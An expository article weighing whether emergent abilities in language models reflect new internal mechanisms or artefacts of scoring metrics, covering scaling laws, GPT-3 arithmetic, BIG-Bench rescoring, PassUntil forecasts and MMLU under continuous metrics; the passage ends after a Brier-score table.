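# Emergent abilities in language models: new internal mechanisms or effects of measurement

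## What emergent abilities are, and the two explanations of them

Emergent abilities are abilities that large language models have and smaller models of the same kind lack. The term took hold in 2022, after researchers gathered dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while large ones did much better. One explanation is that a new mechanism forms inside the network. The other is that the network improves steadily and the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. Proponents of both explanations agree that the large models can do the tasks.

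### Prediction, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, a program runs the network over a very large body of text and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody programs the model to add or translate. If it acquires these skills, it does so as a by-product of getting better at predicting the next token.

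Per-token loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, usually averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

This quantity falls with surprising regularity as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers (the network design behind most current language models) with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. For a model with $N$ parameters and ample data, they fitted

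$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}.$$

This is a power law, so doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the model's starting size. The formula gives a loss of about 4.0 for a million parameters and about 2.3 for 1.5 billion, which means the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from roughly 2% to roughly 10%. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and the amount of computation (0.050), each of which holds when the other factors are not limiting performance. Later fits changed the exponents and the advice on how to divide a budget between parameters and data, but they still showed the loss falling smoothly.

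A scaling law describes an average over many tokens, though. Kaplan and colleagues' test set contained 660 million tokens of web text, and very few of those would have been answers to arithmetic problems. A skill could therefore appear suddenly, or fail to appear, without visibly changing the curve.

### The claim of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' performance curve. They measured size by the number of parameters and by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training. They looked for scores that stay near chance up to some threshold of size and then rise well above chance.

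Arithmetic is the standard example. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, includes one on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on this test stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. Accounts differ on where the jump occurs. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures from Deep Ganguli and colleagues for three-digit addition alone: 1% correct at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. In those figures, most of the rise comes after 13 billion. *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a Google Research blog post on the 2022 paper, also describes GPT-3's performance on multi-digit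 addition as flat from 100 million to 13 billion parameters.

MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, is a broader example. Across GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

A third example, Word in Context, best illustrates the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable. The test asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Given one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla scored at chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google later scaled PaLM, a one-directional model like GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance, which showed that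 the flat results had misled GPT-3's developers about the cause.

The 2022 claim thus has two parts, sharpness and unpredictability, and either can occur without the other. A score may rise steeply at a model size that someone correctly forecast from another measurement, or it may rise slowly and still surprise anyone who tested only the smallest models.

Wei and colleagues qualified their claims more carefully than many later retellings do. They thought the scale at which an ability emerges could vary between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. They also checked the per-token loss on six of the emergent tasks and found it improving at model sizes where the task score was still flat. They concluded that strict scoring could hide gradual progress,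 but that this was at best part of the explanation, since jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

These findings concern models from 2020 to 2022, and the thresholds are now of historical interest. Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, on a set of school mathematics problems. The cause of the jumps is unresolved and still matters, because it affects how far anyone can trust a forecast made from smaller models.

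### The mechanism explanation and the measurement explanation

According to the mechanism explanation, the score jumps because the model has acquired a new computation. Size might matter most simply because of depth. Each layer of a transformer reads the output of the layers below it, so a task that takes several steps in sequence may need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) makes this argument with a retrieval problem that a transformer below a minimum depth cannot solve under any scoring rule. Depth is unlikely to be the only reason. Kaplan and colleagues found that average loss hardly depends on depth when the number of parameters stays the same, although an average could miss a threshold for one skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) argues instead that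 abilities appear abruptly when a model learns a particular pattern of attention, and that larger models learn such patterns faster on average. Its evidence includes patching, which means copying an internal quantity from one model or run into another to test its effect. Patching a small set of components produced abilities earlier than they would otherwise have appeared. If the mechanism explanation is right about an ability, the jump should remain when the scoring rule changes, and researchers should be able to find a part of the model that the ability depends on.

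According to the measurement explanation, an ability can seem to appear suddenly even if the network improves gradually. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued for this explanation in 2023. Arithmetic tests usually score by exact match, which gives 1 if every token of the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 + 278. An answer of 376 is much closer than −9.34, but both get 0, so the score doesn't change when a model improves from one to the other. The chance of getting every token right stays tiny while the model is middling on each token, and climbs quickly once it is good on each. Small tests can also hide early progress, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred. On this view, partial credit and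 larger tests should turn the jump into a gradual rise.

Neither explanation easily rules out the other. According to Quanta Magazine, Jason Wei replied that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. That is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't address what caused the jump. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic raised a stronger objection, that some jumps persist on one-step predictions and under continuous scores, where multiplying probabilities cannot explain them. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said that the Stanford paper doesn't show how to predict which scores will jump. If she is right, the measurement explanation could account for the sharpness of the jumps but leave much of their unpredictability unexplained.

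### Heuristics, general algorithms and circuits

Two pupils who add in different ways would do equally well on a test drawn from their homework. One has memorised many sums and a few tricks, such as that two numbers ending in 5 add up to a number ending in 0. The other knows the single-digit sums and how to carry, which is enough to add numbers of any length. To add 4,787 and 3,256, the second pupil adds 7 and 6, writes down 3, carries 1, and works leftward to 8,043. The first pupil can answer 25 + 25 quickly but can't answer 4,787 + 3,256 unless they have memorised that sum.

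Each memorised sum or trick is a heuristic, a narrow internal rule that gives right answers only for some inputs. Carrying is a general algorithm, meaning that it gives right answers across the whole task, including for inputs unlike any in the training data.

To find out which method a network uses, researchers have to look inside it. The main parts of a transformer are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position. A circuit is a connected set of these parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or internal features and the edges are the flow of information between them.

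A circuit can implement either a general algorithm or a trick that works only on some inputs, and the usual way of finding circuits doesn't settle which. Researchers represent an ability by a set of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as found when it recovers the model's performance on that set. If the set contains only short sums, for example, a circuit may pass this test and still fail on longer ones.

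Consolidation is the claim that, as scale and training increase, one general algorithm replaces a network's many heuristics for a task or absorbs them. This asks for more than the appearance of an algorithm. A pupil who learns to carry does not forget that 25 + 25 is 50, and may go on answering that one from memory. A network might likewise gain an algorithm and keep all its heuristics, in which case nothing has consolidated. (Barez and colleagues use the same word for something else, the stage of training at which a network's internal features stop drifting and settle.)

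### Jumps across model sizes and jumps during training

The literature uses "jump" for two different observations. Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes, so each point on their curves is a separate network, and the points can be far apart. The three-digit addition figures above include no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Across this more than thirteenfold gap, a steep slope looks the same as a true step. Models from different families also differ in more than size. PaLM and GPT-3, for example, were trained on different data. Even within a family, each size usually represents a single training run, with its own random starting weights and data order.

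The other kind of jump occurs within a single training run. Researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in training, and test each one. Only the amount of training differs between checkpoints, and saving more of them gives a finer curve. Researchers can also compare neighbouring checkpoints to see which parts of the network changed while the score was rising. The best-known jumps of this kind are the appearance of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it last time, and grokking, in which a small network fits its training examples early but generalises only much later.

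Strictly, the 2022 definition covers only jumps across model sizes. Applying evidence from training runs requires assuming that a larger model is similar in the relevant respect to a smaller model after more training, since both have lower loss. Wei and colleagues provide some support for this assumption. They plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity, which is the exponential of the per-token loss, on Wikipedia text, and the curves resembled those plotted against compute. They also warned that perplexity and compute are closely correlated in those two families but might not be in others. The assumption fails when a task needs more layers than a network has, because further training cannot add layers, so we cannot learn much about limits of depth from studying checkpoints.

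### Score, mechanism and generality

Much of the confusion over emergence comes from failing to distinguish whether a score jumped, whether a new mechanism formed, and whether that mechanism is general.

Determining whether a score jumped requires more than one scoring rule, a test large enough to distinguish a low score from zero, and enough models or checkpoints around the supposed threshold. To determine whether a new mechanism formed, researchers have to identify the circuit, follow it over training or model size, and intervene on it to see whether the ability changes, because a curve of scores doesn't show what happens inside the network. Testing for generality requires measuring performance on inputs that the heuristics could not cover.

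Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes. Barez and colleagues point out that a score can jump while the mechanism behind it builds up gradually. In grokking, their example, the general circuit grows while the network still relies on memorised answers, and the score rises once the circuit dominates. Exact match may also jump without any new mechanism. Even a real circuit may be just another narrow heuristic, such as one that works only for sums ending in 5.

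Some researchers would include evidence about a network's internal workings in the definition of emergence. David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, whose argument Berti and colleagues adopt, hold that an accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot show emergence by itself. They ask for a compact description of what the network is doing that predicts its behaviour without reference to individual weights. This is a sensible standard of evidence, but it is awkward as a definition because if an ability counts as emergent only once someone has found the mechanism, the mechanism explanation is true by definition and cannot be tested. The 2022 definition is cruder, but it allows evidence to show that either explanation is wrong.

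Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, and judge that most have never been tested for an internal mechanism.

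## Multi-digit arithmetic in GPT-3 and the effect of the metric

The best-known challenge to claims of emergent abilities starts from GPT-3's arithmetic results. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.4% of three-digit additions, 25.5% of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, according to the results table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022). Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists addition of four- and five-digit numbers as an ability that appears only at that size.

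*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tests the measurement explanation on GPT-3's four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Suppose that the per-token loss on the answers falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad c > 0,\ \alpha < 0.$$

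This curve has the same form as Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, written with a negative exponent. Schaeffer and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and any smoothly falling curve would work.

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct token, so undoing the logarithm gives

$$p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}\right).$$

As the model grows, the loss shrinks towards 0 and $p$ climbs smoothly towards 1.

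Now suppose the answer is $L$ tokens long and the test uses exact match, so that the model scores 1 only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L}.$$

A gentler score is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside insertions and deletions, its expected value is the expected number of wrong tokens:

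$$\text{token edit distance} \approx L(1-p).$$

The table applies both formulas to four values of $p$.

| Probability $p$ per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

When $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, exact match on five tokens rises almost twentyfold, from 3% to 59%. The edit distance falls at a constant rate, by half a token for every increase of 0.1 in $p$. Someone who saw only the exact-match column might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add between the first two rows.

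### The size of the test

Schaeffer and colleagues call the smallest difference a test can register its resolution. For exact match, this is 1 divided by the number of test items. Success rates under exact match shrink geometrically as answers get longer, so they can fall below this resolution. A model that gets each token right with probability $p = 0.5$ produces a correct ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such problems, it will get none right about 91% of the time.

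*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on 2,000 random problems for each arithmetic task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would still score zero on such a test about one time in seven, but a success rate of 1% would show up clearly. Failure to detect low success rates therefore explains less about GPT-3's arithmetic results than about results from tests with a hundred problems or fewer.

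Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers had tested few large models, so the upper part of the curve had few points on it.

### Rescoring GPT-3

If this account is right, the jump should disappear when answers are scored by edit distance. Under exact match, it should become a measurable slope once the test is large enough. Longer answers should reduce exact-match accuracy geometrically but worsen edit distance only roughly in proportion to length. Schaeffer and colleagues tested these predictions on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two worked examples.

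Under exact match, scores on both tasks jumped as model size increased for answers of four or five digits. Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, and the scores improved gradually with size. When they generated more test problems, even the 350-million-parameter model did better than chance under exact match. The effect of answer length also roughly matched their prediction.

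The strength of this experiment is that it keeps the outputs fixed, so a change in the models cannot explain the difference between the two charts. However, it includes only four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap. A line through four points will look smooth under a score that gives partial credit, even if an abrupt change occurred inside that gap. Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted the shape of the curves but did not use the three smaller models to forecast the largest model's score, which would have been a better test of whether the ability was predictable.

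### BIG-Bench, LaMDA and vision models

Most of the other models with reported emergent abilities were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-Bench. They first computed an automatic score that flags a large rise relative to the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. This score can only suggest emergence, so they also checked Wei's hand-annotated list, where the claimed abilities fell under 4 metrics. More than 92% of these abilities fell under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

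The 92% is the share of emergence claims that were based on one of these two metrics, not the share of emergent abilities that vanished on rescoring. Nobody rescored all of those cases. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how often BIG-Bench uses these two metrics in general, which isn't reported with it. If most tasks use one of them, most claims of emergence would involve one of them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways and that the other metrics rarely showed a jump. The count excludes GPT-3's four-digit additions because Wei lists them separately from the BIG-Bench tasks.

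Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the possibility of coincidence. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will show a jump by luck. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, but their own figures multiply to about 88,000, and fewer still if most tasks use only a few metrics.)

BIG-Bench had published the outputs of one model family, Google's LaMDA, so they could be rescored. Schaeffer and colleagues took the tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and applied the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared under this metric. With two options, a model that raises its probability on the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from 0 to 1 on multiple-choice grade, while its squared error only falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Each question needs only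 one choice, so the jumps could not have come from multiplying probabilities over a long answer. However, this evidence comes from a single family, and other exam questions have behaved differently under continuous metrics.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create emergent abilities in image models, where they knew of no reports of sudden jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images reconstructed with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped for some cutoffs. A transformer that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but its score jumped when it had to get several in a row right. A convolutional network, an older design for images, showed the same pattern on handwritten digits.

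These experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, but they can't prove that this happened in GPT-3.

In the May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, they made the weaker claim that it is possibly responsible for some of them. Both versions include the caveat that language models may still have emergent abilities, and the later one allows that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly while others are due to the metric. Retellings that say the paper refuted emergence altogether overstate its claim.

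### Digits of unequal difficulty

The formula $p^L$ assumes that token errors are independent and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that neither is true.

The lack of independence between tokens matters less than one might expect, because researchers normally measure per-token loss with the correct earlier tokens in place. Multiplying the probabilities of each correct token given the ones before it gives the exact probability that the model will produce the correct answer when sampling, without assuming independence.

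The digits' unequal difficulty is a more serious problem. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) gives the example of 592 × 392, which is 232,064. Two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, confidently predicted the correct first digit, although they most likely had no general method for multiplication. A rough estimate gives the first digit, since 600 × 400 is 240,000, but it doesn't give the middle digits.

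GPT-3's scores also suggest that a single per-digit accuracy $p$ does not carry over from one task to the next. If every digit of a sum were equally hard, 80.4% on three-digit addition would imply about 75% on four-digit addition, where the answers are one digit longer. The model got 25.5%. Either longer sums must contain harder digits, or the model must be less accurate on all their digits.

This is a problem for edit distance too. Suppose a model gets four digits of a five-digit answer right with probability 0.99 each, and the remaining digit, which depends on a carry, with probability 0.2. Exact match is then 0.19 and the average edit distance is 0.84. If a larger model has learned to handle carries and gets the hard digit right with probability 0.95, exact match rises to 0.91 and the average edit distance falls to 0.09. That fall is modest compared with the maximum of about five. Averaged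 over many problems and measured on a few widely spaced models, a sudden gain in ability could easily look like gradual improvement.

### Predicting the score that matters

Jason Wei replied in 2023 in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post on his website. He made the familiar point that people asking for a sum want the right answer, and he also proposed a test for the measurement explanation. If smooth metrics track what is really happening, researchers should be able to measure them on small models, extrapolate to a large one and use the result to predict its exact-match score. Wei knew of no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. His own 2022 paper had found that loss improved at model sizes where the scores were still flat, but he and his co-authors could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

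He also objected that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In one BIG-Bench task, the model has to transliterate text using the International Phonetic Alphabet, and the loss itself has a large kink. On other tasks, several metrics that award partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as the strict ones. The kink is better evidence, because metrics that award partial credit can also be harsh. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of BLEU, which compares short runs of words in the output with a reference text. A three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly gets a BLEU score of 0, because it contains no run of four words.

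Wei also points to tasks where performance gets worse over several model sizes and then rises sharply. If exact match is $p^L$, it can fall only when $p$ falls, so a steadily improving $p$ cannot produce this pattern.

Wei also answered two complaints about the charts. Some critics blamed the logarithmic axis for model size, so he replotted one of the 2022 curves on an ordinary axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained. Others said that the curve would surely be smooth if someone trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei accepted this as likely but thought it missed the point, since nobody could extrapolate the later rise from the flat part. This second reply defends the claim that the rise is unpredictable more than the claim that it is sharp, and it would not establish that a new mechanism had formed.

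### Tasks that need every part right

In his 2023 blog post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two camps. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% over a narrow range. Barak agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues up to this point, but he disagrees that the hurdle is an arbitrary choice. A long chain of reasoning works only if every step is right, because one bad step can ruin all that follow. The all-or-nothing requirement is therefore part of the task, and giving partial credit would measure something else.

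He adds that, in practice, we often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until somebody has solved it. Without knowing the parts, we can't multiply their probabilities, so even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which new tasks it will manage.

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this kind of task in an experiment where they knew its component parts. They trained small diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. They left some of the eight combinations out of the training set, then asked the models to generate the missing ones. To score an image, they trained three simple classifiers to identify its shape, colour and size, and multiplied the probabilities that each was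 correct.

The models learned combinations closer to the training data first. They could produce combinations that differed from the nearest training example in one property before they could produce the small blue triangle, which differed in two. The ability to produce the triangle appeared suddenly, around the 40th pass through the data. When Okawa and colleagues replaced the product with a score that added up the three properties, progress looked smooth, which they called deceptive. A model that has mastered shape and size but still makes the triangle red gets most of the points on the additive score even though it cannot draw a blue triangle.

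They also offer a simple formula. Suppose a task needs $n$ basic skills, and at each training step the model has probability $p$ of acquiring any skill it lacks. If the model learns the skills independently and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.05$, a model has a 64% chance of having a given skill after 20 steps, but only an 11% chance of having all five skills. After 60 steps, the chances are 95% and 79%. Here $p$ is a rate of learning rather than the probability of a correct token, but multiplying the probabilities has the same effect.

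The formula matches the experiment less closely than it seems to. In the image models, colour lagged behind the other two properties until late in training, so much of the sudden success came from one late skill. Multiplying the accuracies of several half-learned skills would have produced a similar curve for a different reason. Okawa and colleagues found partly similar behaviour on photographs of faces, but they warn against applying their results directly to large models.

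A combined ability can appear abruptly even when its parts have improved gradually and no new computation has formed, so neither Barak's argument nor this experiment supports the mechanism explanation. They do show that calling such a jump a mirage can mislead, because users experience it whichever metric the researcher chooses.

### Measuring very small success rates

Wei had asked for a forecast of the strict score itself. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) attempted one in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, without switching to partial credit. They agreed with Schaeffer and colleagues that poor resolution hides early progress, but thought that a smoother metric did not explain the sudden rise in the strict score.

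Their method, PassUntil, has the model answer the same question repeatedly until it succeeds a set number of times, usually once or twice. If $r$ successes take $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They capped attempts at around 100,000 per question, so the method can detect success rates near one in 100,000. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, where a model guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time.

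From the usual scaling law, and with much the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues, they derived a law for the success rate $P$ of a model with $N$ parameters. The constants $c$ and $\alpha$ are positive here:

$$P(N) \approx \exp\left(-cN^{-\alpha}\right), \qquad \log(-\log P) \approx \log c - \alpha \log N.$$

The second form is useful because it is a straight line. If the points on a plot of $\log(-\log P)$ against the logarithm of model size fall on a line, growth is regular and one can extend the line to larger models.

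Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and fitted the law to the models up to 1.5 billion. They tested the models on writing short programs, working out dates, and guessing a film from a string of emoji. The emoji task is on Wei's list of emergent abilities, where it appears only in PaLM at about 62 billion parameters. Results on all three tasks followed the straight line closely. For the 2.4-billion-parameter model, their best method predicted a success rate of 5.987% on programming, against a measured 5.990%. On the emoji task it predicted 0.31%, against a measured 0.26%, a relative error of about 19%.

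So a 2.4-billion-parameter model had a small but measurable ability at a task on which the 2022 charts showed no ability until models were much larger. This is good evidence for the measurement explanation on these tasks. The forecasts are less impressive than the programming figure suggests, because the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest model in the fit.

Hu and colleagues then tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt, with 20 questions per task. On five of them, performance improved faster than the law predicts, so the plotted line bent as the models got larger. These curves were still smooth, but a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three tasks, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts, so some points were missing.

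Hu and colleagues proved that when a task needs several steps to succeed, and the success rate of each step follows the law, growth in the combined rate slows down relative to the law. Progress on the easy steps raises the combined rate quickly at first, and then the hardest step holds it back. The need for several steps therefore can't explain the acceleration on these tasks as long as the separate steps improve regularly, although multiplying their success rates can make a score look sudden on an ordinary chart.

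Their alternative is that the network contains two circuits for the task, each improving at a regular rate. One works fairly well in small models but improves slowly, and it dominates at first. The other starts out worse but improves faster, and the plotted line bends where it overtakes the first. This would be a form of the mechanism explanation in which no new circuit appears suddenly, and it resembles what the first stage of consolidation might look like. Hu and colleagues found that a two-circuit curve fitted the data better than a straight line, but this was to be expected because the curve has four adjustable numbers and a line has two. They did not look inside the models for the circuits, and they call their validation superficial.

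Later work has not settled the limits of such forecasts. Berti and colleagues report that Ye and colleagues found emergent abilities harder to predict than other abilities, but not entirely unpredictable.

### How fast the loss on sums has to fall

The straight-line form also shows how much work the scoring rule can do in GPT-3's case. Applying it to the exact-match formula $p^L$, with $\alpha$ again positive, gives

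$$\log(-\log(\text{exact match})) = \log L + \alpha \log c - \alpha \log N.$$

The length of the answer changes the height of this line but not its slope, which depends only on $\alpha$. On an ordinary chart with a logarithmic axis for model size, the curve for a ten-token answer is therefore the same as for a one-token answer but shifted towards larger models, and it rises no more steeply.

In Ganguli and colleagues' figures, accuracy on three-digit addition rises from 1% at 6 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. These figures imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.8 up to 13 billion parameters and about 0.9 beyond that, a difference that rounding in the 1% figure could explain. GPT-3's addition is therefore compatible with regular growth across these three model sizes.

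But Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for ordinary text was 0.076. With that exponent, going from 1% to 80% accuracy would have required a model about $10^{17}$ times larger, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3 made that jump with a 29-fold increase in size. The formula reproduces this only if the loss on the digits of sums fell with an exponent about twelve times that of ordinary text.

This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which only requires the loss to fall smoothly. But it does mean that exact match alone cannot turn a language model's slow, general improvement into the jump that people saw. Something about addition improved unusually fast between 6 and 175 billion parameters, and it is impossible to tell from the scores whether it was a single procedure for carrying digits or a growing number of narrow rules. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*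 (2024), a study of how Google's Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers, started from the expectation that a model good at sums would have learned general rules, and found that this one had not.

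## Multiple-choice exams under continuous metrics

The argument about GPT-3's sums relied on answers several tokens long, so it does not apply to multiple-choice exams, where each answer is a single choice. Most research on these exams uses MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. An evaluator usually gives the model a few solved questions, then a new one, and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the four options. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer.

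MMLU is a good test of the measurement explanation partly because it has 14,042 questions. A model that guesses will typically score within about 0.4 percentage points of 25%, so a score of 27% is almost certainly better than guessing. The test can therefore detect small improvements in accuracy, but the scoring rule can still keep accuracy flat while a model improves. For example, if a model raises its probability on the correct option from 0.10 to 0.24 while a wrong option stays at 0.40, its accuracy on that question remains 0. The evaluator already has these probabilities and can compute a continuous score from them. If the measurement explanation is right about MMLU, that score should improve steadily while accuracy is flat.

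### Scores plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. They used nearly the same design and the same text for all three, with four times as much English as Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested it on 12 datasets covering six kinds of task in each language, and plotted the scores against the training loss instead of the number of parameters.

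On eight of the datasets, including tests of trivia, commonsense and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token.

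The points for the three models lay on the same curve, so a small model that had trained for a long time scored about as well as a larger one that had reached the same loss sooner. Du and colleagues checked this with 28 smaller runs, from 300 million to 6 billion parameters and from 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Parameters are normally adjusted in smaller steps towards the end of a run, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs slightly from a finished model. All 28 were finished models, and their results still followed common curves. On the four difficult datasets, all 28 scored close to chance.

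Du and colleagues therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Their definition implies a threshold in model size as well. For a fixed amount of training data, suppose that the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that an extremely large model would approach on that amount of data. The loss falls below a threshold $\eta$ when

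$$N > \frac{N_0}{(\eta - L_\infty)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

The required model size is very sensitive to the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, halving the gap would make the required model ten times as large. More training data lowers $L_\infty$, which widens the gap and lets a smaller model cross the threshold. This would help explain why emergence happens at such different sizes in different model families. Du and colleagues mention that Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more tokens and better-filtered text.

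They were surprised that four datasets had nearly the same threshold. The similarity is weaker evidence for a common cause than it looks, because all four results come from the same three training runs and one dataset is a translation of another. Each model size was also trained only once, and repeated runs can produce two separate clusters of MMLU scores.

### How a guessing model can improve its Brier score

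Du and colleagues rescored the MMLU and C-Eval results with two continuous metrics. One was the correct-choice probability, the average probability the model gives to the right option. It stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold and then rose, as accuracy did.

The Brier score, for which lower is better, was already falling before the threshold. This is consistent with the hidden progress that the measurement explanation predicts, but a model can also lower its Brier score without learning anything about the answers.

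Suppose each of the four options is correct equally often, as Du and colleagues found for both exams. A model assigns a probability of 0.7 to option A and 0.1 to each of the others, regardless of the question. When A is correct, its Brier score is $0.3^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 0.12$. When B, C or D is correct, the score is $0.7^2 + 0.9^2 + 2 \times 0.1^2 = 1.32$. The average is 1.02. The table shows how the score changes as the probability assigned to A falls.

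| Probabilities on A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Average probability on the correct option | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25%, choosing at random | 0.25 | 0.75 |

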